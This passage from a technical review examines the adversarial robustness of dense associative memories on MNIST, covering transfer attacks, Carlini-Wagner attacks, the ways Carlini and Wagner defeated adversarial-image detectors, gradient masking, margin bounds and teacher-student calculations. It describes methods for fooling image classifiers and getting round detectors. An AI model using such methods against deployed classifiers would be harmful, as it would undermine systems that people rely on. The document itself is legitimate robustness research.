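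The results for n = 2 and n = 3 are a partial control, since they show that the procedure can produce images that transfer. Images generated with the n = 2 network fool the n = 3 network 50.7% of the time, and images generated with the n = 3 network fool the n = 2 network 33.9% of the time. But these two networks are much more similar to each other than either is to the n = 30 network, and a weak attack may transfer only between similar networks.

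One remedy is to push images further past the source's boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, introduced an attack that controls this directly. To turn an image x into an image x′ of a target class t, it minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

Here Z_i is the logit of class i (its score before the softmax), and the constant c balances the size of the change against success. At κ = 0 the attack gains nothing from raising the target class's logit above its closest rival's, so it stops at the boundary, whereas at κ = 20 it gains until the target class leads by 20. In their experiments, transfer between ordinary networks rose with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. A network trained with defensive distillation, which had defeated several earlier attacks, required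 κ = 40. *TREND* also found that a higher κ improves transfer but requires larger changes.

A DAM version of this attack could use the sums inside the tanh as logits, with values of κ suited to their scale. Krotov and Hopfield continued their descents beyond the boundary to show the final images, but they give cross-model error rates only for the images one step past the boundary. It would be useful to measure the error at n = 30 as a function of the size of the change, since a large enough change turns one digit into another.

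The experiments did not include the most important surrogate, a second network with n = 30 trained from different random weights. Anyone who knew that the target was a DAM with n = 30 could train one. The 5.77% error on adversarial images from the n = 20 network suggests that a surrogate of similar order may not be enough for a successful attack, but it does not show how well images from a surrogate of equal order would transfer.

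Studies of other defences show that transfer depends heavily on the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used 2,000 ImageNet photographs to compare surrogates with and without adversarial training. Images made on the adversarially trained surrogates consistently lowered the accuracy of other models more, and the effect was most striking when the targets were also adversarially trained. Testing a defended model only with images made on undefended models can therefore miss its main weakness.

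The most robust surrogate is not necessarily the best. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, by their accuracy under a white-box attack. It found no consistent relation between a surrogate's rank and how well its images transferred, with correlations ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. This is compatible with the finding of *Defense That Attacks*, which compared defended surrogates with undefended ones. For DAMs, it would make sense to try several surrogates with large n instead of assuming that n = 30 is the strongest source.

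*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends surrogates whose most sensitive pixels are also sensitive in other systems of the same family. It also warns that the common practice of using a single undefended network as the surrogate can overestimate how well an attack transfers in general, because a high success rate may be due to the choice of surrogate. With DAMs, the more likely error is that a poorly matched surrogate makes the target look robust.

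Attackers can also combine surrogates. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, reports that combining several surrogates improves transfer and fine-tuning them improves it further. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) averages the logits of two networks, attacks the average, and reports gains even against adversarially trained targets. An attacker targeting a DAM could combine networks with n = 2, 3 and 20, or several with n = 30, after putting their scores on a common scale.

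The 2026 review also recommends saving adversarial images in an ordinary format such as PNG before testing them. This rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels, which could move an image back across the decision boundary if it had crossed by only one small step. Krotov and Hopfield don't report whether they rounded their images, and their update rule has no step that keeps pixels within the permitted range.

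### Confidence in rubbish images

The other cross-model test uses the images that the networks generated from noise, 1,000 per network and 100 for each digit. These images have no true label, so Krotov and Hopfield measured confidence instead of error. They converted the ten outputs Y into probabilities with a softmax:

$$P_\alpha=\frac{\exp(\beta_{\text{sm}}Y_\alpha)}{\sum_{\gamma}\exp(\beta_{\text{sm}}Y_\gamma)}$$

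The confidence is the largest of the ten probabilities. The slope β_sm, which is separate from the slope of the tanh, determines how strongly a difference between outputs affects it. Krotov and Hopfield wanted the average confidence to match the accuracy on clean digits, which is about 98.5%. If one output is +1 and the other nine are −1, this requires

$$\frac{e^{\beta_{\text{sm}}}}{e^{\beta_{\text{sm}}}+9e^{-\beta_{\text{sm}}}}\approx 0.985,$$

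which gives a slope of about 3.2. Because the outputs always lie between −1 and +1, 98.5% is also the highest confidence possible at this slope. The lowest is 10%, when all ten outputs are equal. The table shows the mean confidence for each pair of networks.

| Images made with | Confidence at n = 2 | Confidence at n = 3 | Confidence at n = 20 | Confidence at n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 10% | 10% |
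| n = 3 | 98.3% | 98.5% | 10% | 10% |
| n = 20 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 25.2% |
| n = 30 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

The n = 2 and n = 3 networks give the speckled images generated from either of them almost the maximum confidence, while the n = 20 and n = 30 networks give them the minimum. Krotov and Hopfield compare the large-n response to that of a person who sees at once that the images are meaningless. However, the images from n = 20 look like digits, and the n = 30 network gives them a mean confidence of only 25.2%. If most of the individual scores are close to either 10% or 98.5%, the n = 30 network confidently accepts only about one in six of these images.

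Low overlaps may explain both results. At n = 30, the sums inside the tanh grow roughly as the 29th power of the overlaps, so halving every overlap divides the sums by about 500 million. All ten outputs can then be close to zero, and the confidence drops to 10%. Fading a digit to half its contrast halves the pixels' contribution to every overlap, but people can still read the digit easily. A test with faded digits would show whether the n = 30 network's confidence depends on what an image shows or mainly on the size of its overlaps.

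The choice of slope also hides a difference between the networks on clean digits. Krotov and Hopfield calculated the slope at which each network's average confidence matches its accuracy: 4.7 at n = 2, 4.6 at n = 3, 4 at n = 20 and 26 at n = 30. The large value at n = 30 means the winning output is often not far above the others. If the gap were the same for every clean digit, it would be only about 0.24, and the confidence at slope 3.2 would be about 19%. The gaps will vary in practice, which raises the average confidence, but the paper does not report that average. Krotov and Hopfield found the same pattern for rubbish images at any slope from 2 to 10 million, so the comparison in the table does not depend on the choice of slope, but a practical detector would depend on it because it needs a confidence threshold that clean digits pass.

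### A large-n network as a detector

Krotov and Hopfield propose running a large-n network beside a more accurate but more vulnerable one. If the large-n network classifies an image with low confidence, the system discards the image as junk. If the large-n network has high confidence but its label differs from the other network's, the system can use the more accurate network's label.

This rule would stop the rubbish images from n = 2 and n = 3, but it can let through the adversarial images that the n = 30 network classifies correctly. Suppose the n = 3 network classifies an altered 3 as an 8, while the n = 30 network classifies it as a 3 with high confidence. The networks disagree, so the system uses 8, the label from the more accurate n = 3 network.

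Rejecting every image on which the two networks disagree would work better. Two networks can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so the networks with n = 3 and n = 30 disagree on at most 3.24% of clean digits. They disagree on at least 95% of the adversarial images made with n = 3. But both networks misclassify at least 47% of the images made with n = 30, and the system would reject those only if the two wrong labels differed.

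An attacker who knows about the detector can also attack both networks together. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection schemes, none based on DAMs, and found ways to defeat all ten. They considered attackers who don't know a detector exists, attackers who know its type but not its parameters, and attackers who know everything about it. Against attackers with full knowledge, five schemes added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

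One of these schemes, by Gong and colleagues, is similar to the DAM proposal in that it places a separate network beside the classifier. That network detected 98% of the adversarial MNIST digits from an attack that ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, with an extra class for "adversarial":

$$G_i(x)=\begin{cases}Z_i(x), & i\le N\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\max_j Z_j(x), & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

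N is the number of ordinary classes, and Z_D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags an image. If an image is flagged, the extra class gets the highest value. Otherwise, the classifier's usual choice does. An ordinary attack on G therefore looks for images that fool both the classifier and the detector. The attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it.

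An attacker facing a pair of DAMs would look for an image that both networks confidently assign to the same wrong class. If the system rejects every disagreement, the attacker has to fool both networks, so the pair is at least as hard to attack as its more robust member. The protection the detector adds against a direct attack then depends on the distance to the n = 30 network's decision boundary, which the transfer experiment did not measure. Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much stronger than it was. This is a particular risk at n = 30, where useless gradients could make an attack fail even if the boundary is close.

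Carlini and Wagner simulated an attacker who knows only the type of detector by training a substitute in the same way on separate data and transferring adversarial images from it to the target. The equivalent test for a DAM detector would use a second n = 30 network as the substitute. Carlini and Wagner also caution against testing only on MNIST, because attacks on some detectors needed slightly larger changes there, while adversarial CIFAR-10 images remained indistinguishable from the originals.

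In *Dense Associative Memories and Deep Learning*, a talk hosted by Microsoft Research, Krotov discussed feeding the output of a convolutional network into a DAM as a possible way to reduce the problem of adversarial images. This would make DAMs easier to apply to photographs, but attackers could then target the convolutional network too. A small change to the pixels can cause a large change in the convolutional features, so a wide margin in the DAM's input space would not guarantee a wide margin in pixel space.

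### Whether images made with large n are a threat

Krotov and Hopfield argue that the adversarial images made with the n = 30 model contain visible parts of the target digit, so any classifier or person should misclassify a substantial share of them. On this view, the errors that smaller-n models make on these images (37.6% at n = 2 and 48.3% at n = 3) are reasonable answers to ambiguous pictures, and the transfer is not a security problem.

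This argument needs human error rates for the same images. A person may notice a faint 8 in a picture and still call it a 3. If nearly everyone calls it a 3 and the n = 2 network answers 8, the attack has succeeded. One could show people the images one step past the n = 30 boundary, without the originals, and ask them to name the digit. One would then have to compare their answers with the network's image by image, because people and a network could each misread 40% of the images without misreading the same ones.

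The test should also include the images from the n = 20 network. They fool the n = 2 and n = 3 networks more often than the n = 30 images do, although Krotov and Hopfield report that the target digit becomes more visible as n rises. If visible parts of the target digit cause the errors, people should misread the n = 30 images at least as often as the n = 20 images, and the small-n networks' higher error on the n = 20 images would need another explanation.

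## Whether steep energy functions widen margins or hide gradients

The transfer experiments do not establish how far an image must move before the n = 30 network misclassifies it. An image's margin is its distance, in a stated norm, to the nearest decision boundary, and a wide margin means a direct attack must change the image more. Even when the margin is narrow, an attack that follows gradients can fail because the gradient is zero, undefined or points the wrong way, which is called gradient masking. Masking gives little protection, because an attacker who estimates the gradient differently, or does without it, can still find the nearby boundary. A steep energy function could widen margins, mask gradients, or do both.

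### Where the gradient can fail

Let Z_γ be the sum inside the tanh for class γ, so that the output is Y_γ = tanh(βZ_γ). By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective C that Krotov and Hopfield's attack lowers is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial v_i}=\sum_{\gamma=1}^{10}2m\,(Y_\gamma-t_\gamma)^{2m-1}\;\beta\,(1-Y_\gamma^2)\;\frac{\partial Z_\gamma}{\partial v_i}$$

The last factor is a weighted sum of the memories, and its weights contain overlaps raised to the power n − 1. The main problems are the factor 1 − Y², which comes from the tanh, and the high powers of the overlaps.

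If βZ is 10, the tanh factor 1 − Y² is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, which is small but usable. But deep-learning software normally works in single precision, where the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Since tanh(10) is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ below 1, the computer rounds it to 1, and 1 − Y² becomes exactly zero. This rounding starts when βZ is about 9 in single precision and about 19 in double precision.

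The tanh in a steep classifier saturates quickly as overlap increases. For large n, Krotov and Hopfield set β to 1/Tⁿ, with T between 500 and 700. For a single memory with a label entry of 1, T = 600 and n = 30, the argument of the tanh is about 0.1 at an overlap of 600, 8.7 at 700 and 20 at 720. A 20% increase in overlap therefore takes the output from about 0.1 to complete saturation.

High powers can overflow single precision, whose largest number is about 3 × 10³⁸. At n = 30, a perfect match between 784 pixels and a memory gives 784³⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, and any overlap above about 19 becomes infinity. The constant β is below 10⁻⁸⁰ at this n, so it rounds to zero, and infinity times zero is undefined. Krotov and Hopfield's n = 30 network worked well on clean digits, so they must have used double precision or rescaled the numbers.

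The error factor (Y − t)^{2m−1} can also vanish, depending on the attacker's goal. Krotov and Hopfield aim at a wrong class, whose output starts near −1 while its target is +1, so the factor is large. If an attacker instead tries to raise the objective for the correct label, all ten outputs may already be within 0.1 of their targets. With m = 30, the factor is then at most 60 × 10⁻⁵⁹, which single precision also rounds to zero.

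### Overflow and its repair

*Improved Robustness and Hyperparameter Selection in the Dense Associative Memory* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) analyses how the large powers in steep energy functions can cause numerical overflow. "Robustness" in the title means numerical stability and tolerance of different training settings, and the paper includes no adversarial attacks. In its example, a network with 10,000 neurons and an exponent of n = 30 produces intermediate values of 10¹²⁰. Double precision can hold numbers up to about 10³⁰⁸, but a large enough n or network would exceed even that.

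Their repair divides each overlap by the number of neurons N before raising it to the power n, and moves β inside F_n. It works because rectified powers are homogeneous:

$$F_n(ax)=a^nF_n(x)\qquad\text{for } a>0$$

Scaling all overlaps by a factor a multiplies every energy difference by the same positive number, so the sign of each update and the ranking of the classes stay the same. During training, β can be chosen to keep the argument of the tanh unchanged. Overflow is therefore an implementation fault, and fixing it by rescaling leaves the decision boundaries exactly the same.

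McAlister and colleagues tested the repair on networks storing 20 random patterns of 100 entries. In the original version, the best temperature and learning rate shifted as n grew, and at large n their search found no good settings. They kept these runs within the range of double precision, so overflow was not the reason. In the repaired version, the good settings stayed near 1/T = 0.9 for n up to 100. The benefit was smaller on MNIST, where the best β moved to about 1 but the range of good settings still shrank with n. A comparison between n = 2 and n = 30 may therefore partly reflect differences in tuning.

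The repair replaces very large numbers with very small ones. At n = 30, single precision rounds the power of any overlap below about 3% of the maximum to zero. McAlister and colleagues consider this milder than overflow because the computation can continue. In a robustness test, though, an unreported zero can be worse than an error message, because the attack's failure can be mistaken for robustness.

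They also claim that dividing the overlaps by N leaves networks with an exponential energy unchanged, but their algebra is wrong. Dividing the overlaps scales the exponent, whereas multiplying eˣ by a constant adds to it. Suppose class A has two memories with overlap 3 and class B has one with overlap 4. The exponentials sum to 40.2 for A and 54.6 for B, so B wins. If all overlaps are halved, the sums are 9.0 and 7.4, so A wins. Subtracting the largest overlap from every overlap, as is usual when computing a softmax, avoids overflow without changing the result.

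### Slope and margin

A modern Hopfield network with one memory for each of two classes shows why a small gradient says little about the margin. Let Δ be the image's overlap with the correct memory minus its overlap with the wrong one. The softmax weight of the correct memory and its slope are

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},\qquad \frac{dp}{d\Delta}=\beta\,p\,(1-p)$$

| Inverse temperature | Slope at Δ = 0.5 | Slope at the boundary | Position of the boundary |
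|---|---|---|---|
| β = 8 | 0.14 | 2 | Δ = 0 |
| β = 40 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 | Δ = 0 |
| β = 400 | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁵, zero in single precision | 100 | Δ = 0 |

The three networks give every image the same label, so their margins are identical. But a gradient attack in single precision moves the image at β = 8 and leaves it unchanged at β = 400. The attacker can avoid this problem by following the gradient of Δ, the difference between the two memories, which does not depend on β. Similarly, an attacker can target the digit classifier's sums Z and ignore the tanh. This doesn't change which class wins, because tanh is an increasing function.

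With more than two memories, steepness can change the decision. Suppose class A has two memories, each with overlap a, and class B has one with overlap b. With the exponential energy, the boundary is where 2e^{βa} equals e^{βb}, so class B wins only if b exceeds a by more than (ln 2)/β, which is 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.017 at β = 40. In the simplified label update of a DAM, the boundary is where 2a^{n−1} equals b^{n−1}. Class B then wins only if b is more than twice as large as a at n = 2, or more than about 2.4% larger at n = 30.

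As n rises, the advantage of having more memories disappears, and the class with the single largest overlap wins. If all memories have the same length, this is also the class of the nearest memory, so the network becomes a nearest-prototype classifier. A steeper energy function therefore widens the margins of class B images but narrows those of class A images.

A network with n = 30 can still be some way from this limit. In the worst case, 1,999 wrong memories all have the same overlap, and the correct memory outweighs them combined only if its overlap is at least 30% larger than theirs. Krotov and Hopfield found that for most test images no other memory contributes nearly as much as the strongest, but their count does not measure the combined contribution of the weaker memories.

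### The margin of a nearest-prototype classifier

In the limit, the boundary between a correct memory A and a wrong memory B is the flat surface where both have the same overlap with the image. This is the boundary of a linear classifier with weights ξᴬ − ξᴮ and no constant term, so the L2 distance to it is

$$d=\frac{\xi^{A}\!\cdot v-\xi^{B}\!\cdot v}{\lVert \xi^{A}-\xi^{B}\rVert_2}$$

For example, suppose two memories with entries of +1 and −1 differ at 100 pixels, so the Euclidean distance between them is 20. If an image has overlap 500 with the correct memory and 440 with the wrong one, its distance to the boundary is (500 − 440)/20 = 3, or 1.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For an L∞ budget, the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the memories, which is 200, so the distance is 0.3, or 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1.

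With many memories, one can take the correct memory with the largest overlap and calculate d for every wrong memory. No change smaller than the lowest of these values can alter the label. The true margin may be larger, because another correct memory can gain the largest overlap before a wrong one does. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, derive this lower bound for nearest-prototype classifiers and show how to compute the exact L2 margin by solving an optimisation problem for the wrong prototypes that could determine it.

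Voráček and Hein also prove that their limit is at least as good as an older one, half the difference between the image's distances to the two prototypes. In the example, if the squared length of the image is 700, the distances are 22 and 24.6, so the older limit is 1.3 and theirs is 3. They used their limits in training and obtained better L2 guarantees on MNIST than neural networks had.

This calculation uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. It also does not include the order n. Once a single memory determines the output, the margin depends on the memories learned in training. If n = 30 networks do have wide margins, their digit-like memories and the objective that shaped them are probably at least part of the cause.

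Adversarial images for prototype classifiers also look similar to those for large-n DAMs. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites work by Saralajew and colleagues on generalized learning vector quantization, which trains prototypes by gradient descent. Adversarial images for those classifiers look like blends of the original image with the target class.

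Khan and colleagues mainly study prototypes placed after a deep network, an arrangement Krotov also suggested for applying DAMs to photographs. The margin is then measured in the network's feature space. If the network magnifies small changes to the pixels by at most a factor L, a margin of ε in feature space guarantees a margin of ε/L in pixel space. For example, a feature-space margin of 3 with L = 30 guarantees a pixel-space margin of only 0.1. For an unconstrained network, L may be so large that the guarantee is useless.

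Khan and colleagues therefore penalised strong magnification during training. On MNIST, their combined model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.20, while accuracy essentially collapsed in the models without the penalty. They enforced the limit on magnification only at sampled points, so the measured robustness is not guaranteed.

### What this implies for the 2017 results

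Krotov and Hopfield's attack takes steps of equal length, which compensates for small gradients but not for gradients that are exactly zero. The attack changed the n = 30 network's label for nearly every image, so exact zeros must have been rare. Rounding errors alone would have changed the images in random directions, but the attack added the strokes of a second digit. Gradient masking therefore did not block these attacks. It also cannot explain why images made with n = 2 fail to fool the n = 30 network, because those images were made using the n = 2 network's gradient.

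Saturation may still have made the attack's path longer. Normalising the step sets the gradient's overall length but doesn't change the relative sizes of its ten terms. Suppose βZ is 5 for the correct class 3 and −2 for the target class 8. The tanh factors are then 0.00018 and 0.071. With m = 30, the error factor is about three times as large for class 3, but the class 8 term is still about 130 times as large as the class 3 term. The attack therefore mostly raises Z₈ and barely lowers Z₃. Near a flat boundary, the shortest path would follow the gradient of Z₈ − Z₃, which weights both classes equally.

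The ghost digits visible at n = 30 may therefore be partly a product of the attack, and a smaller change may be enough to fool the model. The question can't be answered from the pictures without the sizes of the changes.

Small gradients had already affected training. Krotov and Hopfield's 2016 procedure rescaled each update so that the largest change to each memory equalled the learning rate. They write that this keeps the network from getting stuck on a plateau.

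Krotov and Hopfield's 2017 control experiment gives some evidence about the cause. They tested ordinary networks with steeper activations, which still did worse than DAMs, although both kinds of network contain steep powers and can suffer from overflow and tiny gradients. The DAMs' remaining advantage must come from something else, such as the full label update or the training objective. Krotov and Hopfield concluded that other aspects of their training algorithm matter.

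The objective is a plausible candidate because a large m pushes the boundary away from barely correct examples. In 2016, Krotov and Hopfield also tried the usual objective for deep networks, cross-entropy with softmax outputs, and reported worse results without giving numbers. To separate the effects of n and m, one could train four networks, with n = 2 and n = 30 each paired with a small and a large m, and measure their margins.

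### A precedent with saturated networks

Another proposal from 2017 shows how far masking can mislead. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from the branches of biological neurons, which often behave like switches and are either far below or far above their threshold. They trained networks on MNIST with a penalty that pushes every unit towards the flat part of its activation function:

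$$\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\phi_c(h^{l}_i)$$

Here h is the input to unit i in layer l, and λ is the strength of the penalty. For a sigmoid unit, φ_c is the slope of the sigmoid, and for a ReLU it is the ReLU itself. λ increased gradually during training. The table shows accuracy on clean images, followed by accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method with an L∞ budget of 0.25.

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
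|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% / 0% | 98.1% / 0.41% | 99.35% / 5.62% |
| On adversarial images | 92.27% / 81.71% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 99.32% / 83.83% |
| With saturation penalty | 97.01% / 94.43% | 95.24% / 94.59% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

The saturated networks did best under attack in all three columns, although they had not been trained on adversarial images. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks. In one case, they ran the optimiser Adam for 30 million steps but failed to turn a 3 into a 7. L-BFGS, which also uses estimates of the curvature, failed in most cases after 1,000 steps, even when it started from the images the network classified least confidently.

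Nayebi and Ganguli explained these results geometrically. Along a straight line from one digit to another, the output of a saturated network stays almost constant and then switches abruptly, and they took this flatness as a likely source of robustness. But the two-memory example has the same shape at β = 400. Its output is flat on both sides of the boundary, yet the boundary has not moved.

Brendel and Bethge replied within weeks. Their *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) describes an attempt to reproduce the saturated networks. In their sigmoid version, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the others were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so the attack left the image unchanged. The attack succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

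Brendel and Bethge then made the sigmoids less steep, but only while computing the gradient, and tested the resulting images on the original network. Its accuracy was 1.7%, compared with 96.6% under the naive attack. In the ReLU network, the problem was a saturated softmax, and scaling down its inputs reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. Both attacks needed only one gradient step once the gradient was usable.

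Brendel and Bethge did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's source code and say they cannot rule out differences in implementation, so their reply does not prove that the original networks were equally weak. They conclude that nobody had yet shown the reported robustness to be more than a numerical effect.

Their reply also leaves one of Nayebi and Ganguli's arguments untouched, because it concerns a real margin. For a linear classifier with two perpendicular prototypes w₁ and w₂, and an image equal to w₁, the smallest L∞ change that alters the label is

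$$\epsilon_{\min}=\frac{\lVert w_1\rVert_2^2}{\lVert w_2-w_1\rVert_1}$$

This is the L∞ version of the margin formula above. Nayebi and Ganguli showed that ε_min, relative to the typical size of the prototype's entries, is larger when most entries are near zero and a few are large. In simulations, this ratio was almost 40% higher for such prototypes than for prototypes with normally distributed entries.

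Nayebi and Ganguli's attacks often found no adversarial image, whereas Krotov and Hopfield's attack on DAMs found one almost every time. However, the changes it made to the images may not have been the smallest possible. Brendel and Bethge's remedy is easy to apply to DAMs, since lowering β while computing the gradient reduces saturation without moving the decision boundary.

Masking can take forms other than small gradients. In *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks*, Bečková (2024) trained networks whose sigmoids differed in steepness. The networks with steeper sigmoids appeared more robust to the fast gradient sign method on all four of her datasets. Against a second attack, which changes up to three pixels and depends less on the gradient, steepness still helped on MNIST and on pictures of clothing, but not on house numbers or CIFAR-10.

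Bečková attributes the apparent robustness to gradient masking. The median size of the gradients did not predict which networks resisted the attacks, and she concludes that the gradients had become unusable rather than vanished. A tester can therefore overestimate a network's robustness even when its gradients are of normal size.

### Tests for gradient masking

The cheapest test is to inspect the gradients directly. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports such a check on 500 images during a PGD attack with 50 steps. It found no undefined or infinite values, and only 10–30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01. *DRIFT* (2025) adds a comparison that it credits to work by Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020). For a random direction u and a small step η, the gradient should satisfy

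$$u\cdot\nabla_xL\approx\frac{L(x+\eta u)-L(x-\eta u)}{2\eta}$$

A large discrepancy means the software computes the wrong gradient. However, both values are zero where the loss is flat, so the test can miss saturation unless one also checks the gradient's size.

Higher precision and a different loss can remove numerical zeros. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that became so confident after training that their gradients were zero. It traces the zeros to the limits of floating-point numbers and avoids them with a modified version of the DLR loss (difference of logits ratio). In its usual form, this loss is

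$$-\,\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

where y is the correct class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. This suits a DAM, because neither β nor the division of overlaps by N affects the loss if one uses the sums Z as scores.

Another test increases the budget until the attack must succeed. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence with nearly 40% accuracy at this budget and calls that a tell-tale sign of gradient masking. The defence's inventors had concluded that it did not mask gradients, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. The suspected cause of the masking was a numerically unstable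 logarithm.

According to *Keep It Real* (2025), a model that consistently fails against large-budget attacks is more likely to be truly robust at small budgets. This is limited evidence, since even an inefficient attack can succeed with a large enough budget. Krotov and Hopfield's attacks had no budget limit and nearly always succeeded, which meets this criterion but doesn't show how wide the margin is. *Keep It Real* also describes a more direct control that replaces the gradient with random noise. Against one defence based on image compression, the attack worked about equally well with noise, which suggests the gradient contained little useful information.

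Attacks that don't use gradients avoid the problem. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted labels, so a saturated tanh cannot hinder it. In Schott and colleagues' tests, it sharply reduced the apparent margin of an adversarially trained network. But these attacks need many queries, and a weak result may only mean that the attacker stopped too early. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 24.3% for the Square attack, after an average of 2,847 queries, and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, after an average of 1,923. It takes the similarity to its gradient attack results as a sign of genuine robustness, but does not rule out that longer attacks would succeed more often.

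Transfer attacks can also expose masking. If images made on another model fool the target more often than a white-box attack with the same budget, the white-box attack is probably broken. *Fluently Lying* (2026) treats this as the main sign of masked gradients. The n = 30 DAM shows the opposite pattern, but the attack on it had no budget limit, so the comparison is unfair.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines several of these ideas. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes (one uses the DLR loss), an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the gradient-free Square attack. According to Khan and colleagues, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 published defences. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight.

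Testing practice is still uneven. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists too few attack iterations, unsuitable step sizes and the wrong loss as further reasons defences look stronger than they are. *Fluently Lying* uses attacks of up to 100 steps and leaves the full AutoAttack suite for future work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that no single procedure covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

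A DAM with a single label update is one of the easier cases to test. It has no randomness, and no long chain of updates in which the gradient could vanish. One could compute the sums Z in double precision, run AutoAttack on them with stated L2 and L∞ budgets, and run the Boundary Attack using only the predicted labels. The smallest successful change to each image would then give an upper limit on its margin. If all attacks consistently needed larger changes at n = 30 than at n = 2, that would be good evidence that the margins really are wider.

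## Calculations of how much corruption a dense memory tolerates

Attacking a trained network shows only how robust that network is. For simplified dense associative memories, one can calculate how much of a pattern an attacker must change before the network fails to restore it. Of the two calculations below, one covers very large networks that learn from random examples and the other covers networks of a fixed size. Both are about recovering a binary pattern rather than labelling a new digit.

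### A student network that learns from noisy examples

*Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) studies a pair of networks. The teacher stores a single random pattern ξ* with N entries of +1 or −1 and generates K examples from it. The student, which does not have ξ*, stores the examples as memories and looks for a low-energy state, which should ideally be ξ*.

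The robustness calculation uses a classical teacher network of order 2 and a student network of higher, even order n. The teacher draws each possible example with probability proportional to exp(β_T S²/N), where S is the example's overlap with ξ* and β_T is the teacher's inverse temperature. The examples resemble ξ* when β_T is large and are mostly noise when it is small.

Above β_T = 1/2, every example resembles ξ* or its negative, even in a very large network. The student can then find the pattern by settling close to the examples, which Thériault and Tantari call example retrieval. Below 1/2, a single example is almost useless. At β_T ≈ 0.293, the value in their simulations, an example from a network with 1,024 neurons typically has an overlap of about 50 with the pattern, compared with 32 for a random state. In signal retrieval, the student can still find ξ* if it has enough examples,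 because the weak information about the pattern in each one adds up. Thériault and Tantari compare example retrieval to the prototype regime of Krotov and Hopfield's classifiers and signal retrieval to the feature regime.

The model is much simpler than a trained classifier. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, which has a chapter based on the 2024 paper, Thériault (2026) compares such models to a bridge made of ice cream sticks, which can give a rough idea of the physics of a real bridge.

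### An attack that uses one stored example

With noisy examples, the student can have stable states at both ξ* and individual examples, even though those examples contain almost no information about ξ*. An attacker can exploit this by starting from ξ* and replacing a random fraction ε of its entries with the corresponding entries of one example σ. About half of these entries already match, so the attack changes only about ε/2 of the entries in ξ*.

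The altered state has an overlap of about (1 − ε)N with the pattern and εN with the example. In a very large student network at zero temperature, where every update lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged, the next value of entry i is the sign of

$$\eta\alpha\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}\,\xi^*_i+\varepsilon^{n-1}\,\sigma_i$$

The first term is the combined pull of all the examples towards ξ*. The second is the extra pull of the example used in the attack. The two constants are

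$$\alpha=\frac{K\,(n/2+1)!}{N^{n/2}},\qquad \eta=\frac{2\beta_T^2}{(1-2\beta_T)^2}\quad\text{for } n=4$$

The data load α is the number of examples relative to the size of the network. With N = 1,024 and n = 4, a load of 1 means about 175,000 examples. The factor η measures how much each example contributes to the pull towards ξ*. It equals 1 at β_T ≈ 0.293 and 8 at β_T = 0.4, so fewer examples can be enough if they are less noisy.

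Wherever ξ* and σ disagree, the larger term decides. The student therefore recovers ξ* if

$$\varepsilon^{n-1}<\eta\alpha\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$$

Taking the (n − 1)th root of both sides and solving for ε gives the largest attack that the student withstands:

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{x}{1+x},\qquad x=(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}$$

For n = 4 and η = 1, loads of 1/8, 1 and 8 give x = 1/2, 1 and 2, so the thresholds are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The attacker has to change about 17%, 25% and 33% of the entries respectively.

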